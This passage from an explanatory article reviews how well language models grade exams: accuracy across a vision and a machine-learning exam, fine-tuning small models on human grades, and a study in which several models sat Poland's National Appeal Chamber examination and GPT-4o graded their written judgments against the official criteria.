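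Across the 17 open models, accuracy on the vision exam was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy on the machine-learning exam (−0.07). One Qwen model was the least accurate on the vision exam and tied for the most accurate on the machine-learning exam. A school that picks a grading model based on last year's exam may therefore need to test it again on this year's.

Training on human grades worked better than adjusting the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams and tested them on other students' answers. On the vision exam, the average error fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 points, while human graders differed by 2.83 points on the same students. After training, the harsh prompt raised the error by no more than 0.32 points.

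These models were trained to output only marks, which left a human checker nothing else to read. A second version was also trained to give a breakdown by task, using breakdowns that Gemini 3 Flash had written for the training examples. It was less accurate on the machine-learning exam, with an average error of 4.15 points compared with 3.41 for the marks-only version. Because the breakdowns also added Gemini's judgments to the training data, the comparison can't show that explaining a grade makes it less accurate.

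### An official examination in Poland

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its members must pass a state examination. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 examination to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik after the official candidates had finished, with the same time limits. In the written part, the models had to decide a case and draft the judgment, and members of the official jury graded their work by the usual standards.

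GPT-4o also graded the judgments and had to justify its scores. Karp and colleagues took eight criteria and their point values from the examination committee's documents. Of the 100 points, 30 were for using the right law, 30 for analysing the facts, 20 for the structure of the judgment and 20 for style and language.

No model passed the written part, and GPT-4o's grades often diverged from the committee's. There were too few judgments to estimate GPT-4o's error rate reliably, but the official criteria and point values were not enough for it to reproduce the committee's grades. One likely reason is that the criteria assign points for the right legal provisions without specifying which provisions are right for the case. The models' judgments contained incorrect legal citations, and recognizing those requires knowledge of the law or access to its text.
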